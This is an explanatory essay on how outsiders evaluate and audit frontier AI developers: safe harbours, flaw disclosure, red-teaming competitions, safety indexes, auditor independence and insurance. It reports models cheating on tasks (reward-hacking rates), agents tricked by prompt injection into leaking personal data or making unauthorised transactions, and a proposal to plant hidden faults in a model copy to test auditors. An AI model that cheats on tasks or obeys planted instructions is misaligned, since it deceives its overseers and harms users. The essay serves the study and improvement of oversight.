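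The proposed remedy has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within published rules. The researcher must test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, report faults promptly and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise the researcher's account. It could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or it could offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts it suspends.

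Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. The legal promise deals with this fairly well because it depends on what people did, not on who they say they are, so someone who steals data loses the protection. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues think outside review makes this problem manageable, and they insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. No company can protect a researcher from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images for any purpose.

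More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already read a draft and widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, though its scope remained somewhat unclear. Progress after that was slow, and in February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

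In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs firms' programmes for rewarding outsiders who find security faults, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that firms can adopt. A firm that does so agrees to waive conflicting terms of service, take no legal action against the researcher, and vouch for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement covers only research that the researcher reports to the firm, and it contains no appeals process for suspended accounts. It therefore provides most of the legal protections in the 2024 proposal but few of the technical ones.

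Few frontier developers seem to have adopted HackerOne's framework. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names none that had signed up, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI vets applicants for its own red-team network and chooses which members to call on, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish vulnerabilities but asks to coordinate the timing. These programmes are reasonable, but OpenAI's network doesn't help researchers whom OpenAI turns down.

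### Where does a fault report go?

Suppose a student discovers that Larkfield 3 will reveal other users' addresses, and that models from two other companies have the same fault. She needs to tell all three companies, preferably before she makes the fault public. In software security, coordinating bodies have passed on such reports for decades. Coordinated flaw disclosure, which researchers proposed for AI in 2024 and developed further in 2025, would work in much the same way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system in which the student would fill in a standard template and send it to a coordination centre. Companies and government agencies would subscribe to tags, such as the name of a model or a type of harm, and the centre would send her report to the subscribers whose tags matched it. She would also have rules of engagement to follow, and a safe harbour if she followed them.

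The present system is much messier. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve places to report AI faults, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' channels existed. Google's security programme accepted only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. They found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might share the fault. If the student writes only to Larkfield, the other two companies may never hear about it.

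FLARE-AI is an attempt to fix this with one form, which has six required questions and can go to many recipients at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several collaborating organisations have committed to connect their systems. Developers have therefore gone further with flaw disclosure than with safe harbour, perhaps because they lose less by accepting free fault reports than by giving up the right to ban people. It isn't yet clear whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. A shared channel could also create a store of unrepaired faults, which would be very useful to an attacker. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, and the person reporting chooses who receives the report.

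### Competitions and league tables

A public red-teaming competition uses a crowd of testers instead of a few invited experts. In 2025 Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one that targeted AI agents, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people made more than 1.5 million attacks, according to Ferra.ru's *Может навредить по ошибке*, a Russian news report. Over 62,000 attacks succeeded, and newer and larger models were not reliably safer. In some cases, the attacks caused an agent to disclose personal data or make unauthorised financial transactions.

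About one in 24 attempts succeeded, but the ratio means little. Contestants repeat what works and drop what doesn't, so their success rate depends as much on them as on the models. Competitions are much better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. They also aren't fully independent when developers support them, although 2,000 contestants are harder to influence than a team of six.

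Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 to try to measure how common faults are. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and runs the same ones on models from different companies. One benchmark is for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating at a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

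TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains that Gray Swan wants a cheating rate very close to zero because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 such chances a day, a rate of 4.1% would mean cheating about four times every five days, and even a rate of 0.8% would mean cheating about once every six days.

Google's models did far better on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result of any model, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Which company's models are "safest" for a buyer therefore depends on what the buyer needs them for.

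Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has ties to the industry and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model then came last on prompt injection, which is mildly reassuring.

A better check is to compare the tracker with someone else's. CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in October 2026, found cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates are all higher than Gray Swan's, though the Gemini and Grok versions may not match. Both tests put Anthropic near the top and Grok near the bottom, but they rank OpenAI differently. OpenAI took the first four places on Gray Swan's tracker. On CheatBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second to Opus with 39%, so any OpenAI model in that test must have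 done at least that badly. GPT-6.2 Astra's release after CheatBench may explain some of the difference, but the choice of scenarios probably explains more. I wouldn't use either test's percentages to predict how often a model will cheat in an office.

### Do scorecards measure safety or disclosure?

Outsiders can use a scorecard to grade a company as well as its models. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which now includes questions about financial and other ties to outside evaluators. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

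| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D | No |
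| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A careful but secretive company could get an F, while a company could score well by publishing good documents that its staff ignore. The Future of Life Institute largely concedes this. It says it can't verify what companies tell it, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

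The table gives the critics some support. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished below Meta overall, but both beat it on "current harms", the category whose grades rely most on tests of the models themselves.

The experts can't have rewarded disclosure alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most, but none got better than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also criticised those three and Meta for weakening public pledges to pause development. If the "information sharing" grades are dropped and the other five averaged, the only change in the ranking is that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied, swap places.

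The Institute also defends the index as a way to put pressure on companies by making their practices visible and comparable. On this view, a company that stays silent deserves a bad grade, because one that has done the safety work can usually publish some evidence of it with little effort. The pressure seems to bring out information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the previous edition. However, xAI, which had answered before, did not respond in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Survey participation doesn't show whether the pressure makes anyone safer. For now, the index shows fairly well which companies accept scrutiny, but it is weak evidence of which model is less likely to hurt somebody.

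### Protecting auditors the company did not choose

Raji and colleagues argue that outsiders need legal protection and a right to internal access. They begin with what outsiders have found. The US standards agency NIST had access to facial recognition systems and tested them for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. An outside study called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, and in 2019 NIST reported that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

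Companies have often made outside research on their products difficult. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society watchdogs. Most policy proposals in 2022 focused on audits that the company commissions and controls. Raji and colleagues point out that if a company picks the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and need not act on the findings, the audit may differ little from an internal one.

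One proposal is a public-interest oversight board that would vet auditors and arrange the access each audit needs. Law firms, journalists and campaign groups could qualify as well as academics, who may neglect what affected people want to know because they are interested in novel results. Professional standards would limit auditors' legal liability, and auditors who sold a company's secrets to a competitor would lose their credentials. The results would be summarized in a register so that companies could not hide bad ones.

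This access need not mean handing over the model, though developers would object that it lets hostile strangers near their trade secrets. For its facial recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a special interface that protects the models. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries also gave auditors some confidential information. The board would face a more serious difficulty in deciding which critics are respectable. It would have no product to sell, but it might still exclude the awkward ones, as companies do now.

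Without such a board, monitors have to balance independence against access, and the right balance depends on the question they want to answer. Gray Swan and the Future of Life Institute publish rankings that name the companies. Customers need this information, but METR avoided giving it in its May report. However, neither Gray Swan nor the Institute could have discovered how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving, as METR did with inside access. If developers keep more of their strongest models for internal use, outsiders will be able to answer fewer of the important questions, even if they are free to publish. An interface like NIST's could let them test some of those models before release, provided the developer agreed not to train on the test questions.

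## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does it change the findings?

An auditor who depends on the company she examines has a reason to go easy on it. The company can pick someone it expects to be lenient, pay her, and hire someone else next year if it dislikes her report. She can bias her findings without taking a bribe or intending to mislead anyone, by repeatedly choosing the more favorable reading when the evidence supports two.

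Most of the AI evaluators in the news are non-profits that take little or no money from developers, but they need access that only developers can supply. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but that SecureBio got four. SecureBio responded by testing less. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a company's terms can't test the model, and the company can invite another evaluator.

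No study seems to compare dependent AI evaluators with otherwise similar independent ones, so it is hard to tell from AI alone whether this dependence changes what evaluators find. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

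By 2009 hardly anyone trusted the audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before as a control group.

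For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
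- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

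| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than back-checkers did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59% of them over it. The invented readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention there than very low readings would.

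With assigned auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at an assigned plant than at one that had hired it. This suggests that the drop didn't happen simply because better terms attracted better auditors. Some false reporting remained, since even assigned auditors reported far more narrow passes than the back-checkers found, as the last column of the table shows.

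The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did one or the other more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed the behavior only of plants that expected punishment. The estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings from a few control plants are capped, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

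The trial doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors were not assigned. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to see whether back-checkers would start colluding with auditors.

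### Which parts would work for AI?

Assignment would be fairly easy to copy. An outside body could decide who examines Larkfield and forbid Larkfield to dismiss them. Most importantly, the company wouldn't choose its own auditor. The assigning body could draw from a short list of teams with the right skills and no close ties to the company. Some randomness is useful because it makes the assigning body harder to lobby, but it probably shouldn't hold a simple lottery. Random assignment across hundreds of plants spreads the good and bad auditors evenly. With only a handful of leading developers, one unlucky draw could send the weakest team to the most dangerous company.

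Flat fees would also be easy, but back-checks would not, because two honest AI evaluators can disagree a great deal, as the cheating rates from Gray Swan and CheatBench show. With chimneys, two honest testers using the same equipment should get similar readings ten days apart. METR put the speed-up at Anthropic at about two but thought it could be 1.3 or 3. If a second team had come up with 1.4, nobody would know whether METR had been careless, biased or right. A bonus for matching the second team would then mostly reward auditors for guessing that team's result.

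Back-checks would still be useful for the mechanical parts of an audit. A second team could recount the refusals in Larkfield's 2,000 test questions, rerun a test on the same version of the model, or confirm that the auditor had read the logs she cites. For the other parts, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. This may suit AI audits better than chimney inspections. An assigning body could have engineers train a hidden fault into a copy of Larkfield 3 and pay the auditor more if she finds it. The test would then have a known right answer, but it would measure only her skill at finding the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant. If Larkfield's own engineers planted the fault, someone would also have to make sure they didn't tip her off.

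Gujarat also had the advantage that its back-checkers belonged to a separate class of auditors, who never competed for the same plants. An AI auditor's back-checkers would probably be former colleagues of the auditor or have the same donors.

Auditors also need time to learn how a company works. A visit in Gujarat took about a day, while METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks. A new team would have had to start by finding out where everything was. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields like this.

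### Who pays the evaluators now?

METR is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its first funding on an institutional scale came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work, according to RAND (2024). METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be less strict about employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from them if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

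METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and in one report it disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. The free use is probably the smaller problem. With $71 million, METR could buy a great deal of time on public models if a company cut it off, but it needs the developer's agreement to access an unreleased model.

Transluce instead accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes the totals. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all without conditions. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and holds no shares in developers. Anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, must stay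 out of evaluations of that developer's systems.

These are good rules, but the percentages could still make Transluce look biased. It is now assessing OpenAI, and it got over five times as much money from the staff of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own staff. If its report is harsh, OpenAI's defenders can cite this difference. An employee who gives money to an outside evaluator may well want it to be tough on every developer, including her own employer. However, the totals count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out former employees who kept their shares.

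Goodfire has a more direct tie. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any say over Goodfire's work. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. But the standard's rule against control covers only the developer under examination, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule. American cardiologists are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned.

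OpenAI pays some of its outside testers. Stan Ventures, summarising OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing, reports that assessors get either funding or subsidised computing power, and that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This doesn't establish what Apollo Research, for example, receives for its four months inside the company. It also doesn't fully answer the concern that payment could influence findings. Auditors of plants in Gujarat had a reason to report favourably even without a contract requiring it, because they knew the plants would be hiring again the next year.

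LMArena, at the commercial extreme, ranks models by the votes of millions of users and sells evaluation services to some of the companies it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. LMArena (2026) reports that annualized revenue from those services passed $30 million by December 2025, less than four months after they launched, and that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. Its rankings mostly measure how useful people find a model, so a biased ranking would mislead people choosing a model more than it would mislead regulators. But its revenue shows that companies can earn much more by helping developers than by checking them.

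### Job offers, friends and donors

Staff often move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. The AEF-1 checklist question on this covers only evaluators who work "simultaneously" for the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out those who have just left or are about to join. Bak-Coleman found an example of each. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" on the checklist. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

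A four-year ban would disqualify many of the people who know how frontier models work, so disclosure is probably the best the field can do about past jobs. A rule about future jobs would be only a small burden. It could require evaluators to postpone job talks until the report is out, or to leave the team if they can't wait. To METR's credit, it disclosed the talks with Anthropic itself, and Bak-Coleman cited those disclosures. METR has also disclosed that it works from a building that hosts some developers' staff, and that people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

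Bak-Coleman objects more broadly to the donors. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and he doubts that a non-profit in the middle breaks the connection. One test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman asks how such a person would view a safety group with the same links to oil companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers.

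These complaints imply opposite biases. A donor with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring reports, while a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone might prefer alarming ones. METR's findings don't fit either suspicion very well, since it has publicly backed some of Anthropic's conclusions about risk and criticised others. An independent evaluator would behave this way, but this isn't strong evidence of independence, because nobody has done the equivalent of a back-check on METR.

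### Taking the choice away from the company

When donations fund an auditor, the developer doesn't pay its examiner, but it can still choose the examiner and decide what to show it. Donations may also be a poor way to expand the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs "a viable business model". Yet METR was struggling this autumn to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Even with more money, the field can grow only as fast as people learn to do the work.

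An industry levy would provide steadier funding. Every developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses for training, and the fund would pay the auditors. Larkfield would owe the same amount after a harsh report as after a favorable one. The Gujarat trial supports the pool but provides little evidence about the levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves. When a few companies supply nearly all of a fund, each has some influence over it, so the law would have to set the rate and bar those who pay the levy from the fund's board.

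Government assignment comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Under most current American proposals, governments would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers, but the developer would typically select and pay its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A legislature could fix this by keeping the licences and having an agency pick each developer's auditor from the licensed organizations. But the auditor would then want to please the agency. A government eager for fast AI progress could send lenient auditors to everyone, and one with a grudge against a company could send it a hostile team. Choosing at random among qualified teams would limit both risks.

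Rotating auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit already required it, and auditors still invented readings. Plants also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of financial auditors in 2002, but Congress left it out of the law. For AI, rotation would also lose months of accumulated knowledge about a company's systems. It makes more sense when auditors are assigned, with overlapping terms of two or three years so that the old team can brief the new one.

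### Would an insurer be stricter?

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs, so that whoever makes the assessment loses money if it is too generous.

Suppose the law required Larkfield to carry $1 billion of cover, and an insurer believed there was a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer would need about $10 million a year in premiums to break even. If the true chance were 3%, it would lose $20 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a good reason to hire a sceptical evaluator, and Larkfield has a reason to repair faults to lower its premium. Unlike METR, the insurer could also back a demand for proper access with a threat, since Larkfield couldn't operate without cover.

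Larkfield could still shop around for a cheap policy, but an insurer that underpriced the risk would eventually lose money on claims. The delay is a weakness, because a manager can win customers with low premiums and leave before the claims arrive. Even so, the insurer has a better incentive than an auditor Larkfield hires directly, who loses nothing from a lenient report unless someone exposes it.

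Insurers may also pay for safety work that no single company would. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours' houses. Its owner has little reason to care about that, but an insurer that covers most of the street has good reason to. Similarly, an insurer with several AI developers as customers would gain from better tests that all of them could use. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI adds that liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know best what would work cheaply.

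All of this depends on developers being liable for harm, and at present they mostly aren't. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI is too new to have many well-established precautions. Insurers have no reason to worry about harm that nobody can claim for, so compulsory insurance would do little without a broader liability law.

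Insurers don't seem eager for the job either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are reluctant because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed good ways to verify customers' security. This is a bad precedent for the proposal. An insurer that can't check a risk may charge more for it, and then Larkfield gains nothing by being careful.

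### Losses too large to insure

The incentive is weakest for the disasters that worry people most. Suppose Larkfield 3 has a small chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a $20 million safeguard would reduce that chance by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the safeguard would save society $500 million. The insurer can lose at most $1 billion, so it would save only $1 million on average and wouldn't insist on the safeguard. Larkfield's owners could lose their whole company in such a disaster, but they face that loss with or without insurance. A higher limit would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay before going bankrupt, and it wouldn't help with a disaster that killed everyone, because there would be no claims.

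Trout (2024) proposes that government insure catastrophic risk. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a state insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. Because they would pay in advance, it wouldn't matter that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. But the government would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an official who set the fee too low would probably never find out. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which is easy to measure. If the fee depended on nothing else, Larkfield would get no discount for the $20 million safeguard. To give one, the programme would need someone to judge whether the safeguard works and would have to decide who picks that person.

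Another proposal, from Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused. This would give them a reason to monitor each other, and they might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Rival developers would understand the risks much better than an ordinary insurer does. But they would be inspecting a competitor's secrets, and even together they couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes.

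Insurance therefore seems most promising for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, such as leaked data or an AI agent that destroys a customer's files. For catastrophic risks, assigned auditors on a fixed fee seem better, because their incentive to be honest doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay for the damage. The Gujarat auditors had no money at stake in the pollution, but they reported it more honestly once the plants could no longer choose them and someone was checking their work.

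## Does competition between auditors raise or lower standards?

When an auditor's customer is the company she examines, competition could push her to be lenient, because she may otherwise lose the customer to a rival. Competition could also push auditors to invent better and cheaper tests, and some influential proposals for regulating AI depend on that innovation.

### How a regulatory market would work

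In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, and developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators that it has licensed. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed this for AI in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. Companies have the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. The scheme would split the work as follows:

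1. The government chooses an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations, for profit or not, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must sign up with a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
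4. The regulator sets its own requirements, checks that its customers meet them, and can fine those that don't.
5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Hadfield and Clark want competition mainly because it would attract money and talented people to checking AI. They think government engineers have little incentive to invent new methods, while developers invent methods that serve their own goals. A private regulator with a better test could sell it in several countries, and a small country could license a regulator whose methods a larger country had already paid to develop.

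Their most detailed example is a market in red teams that test whether frontier models would help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed team. Nobody yet knows how to quantify this risk, so a group of experts would award licences under a general principle: a team's work must justify high confidence that a model could not make terrorists better at producing certain toxins, even if they used state-of-the-art attacks on it. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence", reassess the licensed teams often at first, and add more specific requirements as they learned more. Larkfield would then pick one of perhaps four licensed teams and pay its fee.

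### Can a licence guarantee quality?

Hadfield and Clark claim that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any regulator that failed to achieve the outcome the government requires would lose its licence. If they are right, the public would be equally safe whichever of the four red teams Larkfield chose, even the cheapest.

This is plausible for harms that happen often. If cars under one regulator crash twice as often as cars under another, the government will see it in the accident statistics. But suppose a licence requires a regulator to keep the chance of a catastrophe at or below 1 in 1,000 per developer per year. One regulator just meets this standard, and a careless rival allows a chance of 1 in 100. Each oversees five developers for ten years. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 95% for the careful regulator and 61% for the careless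 one. More likely than not, both will have perfect records. The government would have to watch five developers for about 600 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that their regulator met the standard.

The experts would therefore have to judge a red team's methods instead of its results, and a licence would be only as reliable as their judgement. This brings back the shortage of government expertise that the market was supposed to relieve. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical staff, but point out that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. This is a good argument for AI in hiring or banking, but a weak one for frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market in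 regulators.

The government could instead measure something that happens more often than a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might test the regulators of drones by trying to break into the systems they oversee. A government team could likewise attack a sample of the models that each red team had cleared, and count the weaknesses the red team had missed. These attacks would resemble the back-checks in the Gujarat trial, and would show which teams are good at finding weaknesses, though not how likely any weakness is to lead to a real attack. Without such a check, it is hard to see what would stop the teams from competing on leniency.

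### The dispute over the rating agencies

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside checks on AI, supports a similar market in independent verification organizations (IVOs). Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that several IVOs should compete to verify each kind of safety claim. The IVOs would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Developers would have reasons to take part, since verification could help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and satisfy large customers. A compulsory minimum standard would protect careful developers from being undercut by careless rivals.

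Hadfield and Freedman cite private bodies that already regulate under government supervision, such as FINRA, which oversees thousands of American brokerage firms. FINRA is a good precedent for private regulation but a poor one for competition between regulators, because a brokerage that finds FINRA too strict can't switch to a more lenient rival.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to one that would. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, whereas the penalties for lenient ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten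 an agency's survival. Scholl expects IVOs to behave the same way, enforcing the government's minimum rules and competing on speed and cost.

He also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they don't want it to burn down. Much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it, so its buyers may prefer a developer that spends its time on new features.

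Hadfield and Clark discuss the rating agencies too, but they blame a lack of supervision. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and the government had no formal system for overseeing them. Scholl replies, in effect, that the government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs. Both descriptions can be accurate, because official recognition gave the ratings legal force, for example in rules about which bonds a pension fund could hold, but didn't mean that an official was checking them. The crisis is therefore strong evidence against licensing without supervision, but weaker evidence against Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

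The threat to revoke an auditor's licence has to be believable, and it may not be when there are few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. If the government closed one of four licensed red teams, the other three would have to examine every developer, possibly in the middle of a crisis, so a minister might well prefer to impose a small fine.

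### Honest auditors and a choosy client

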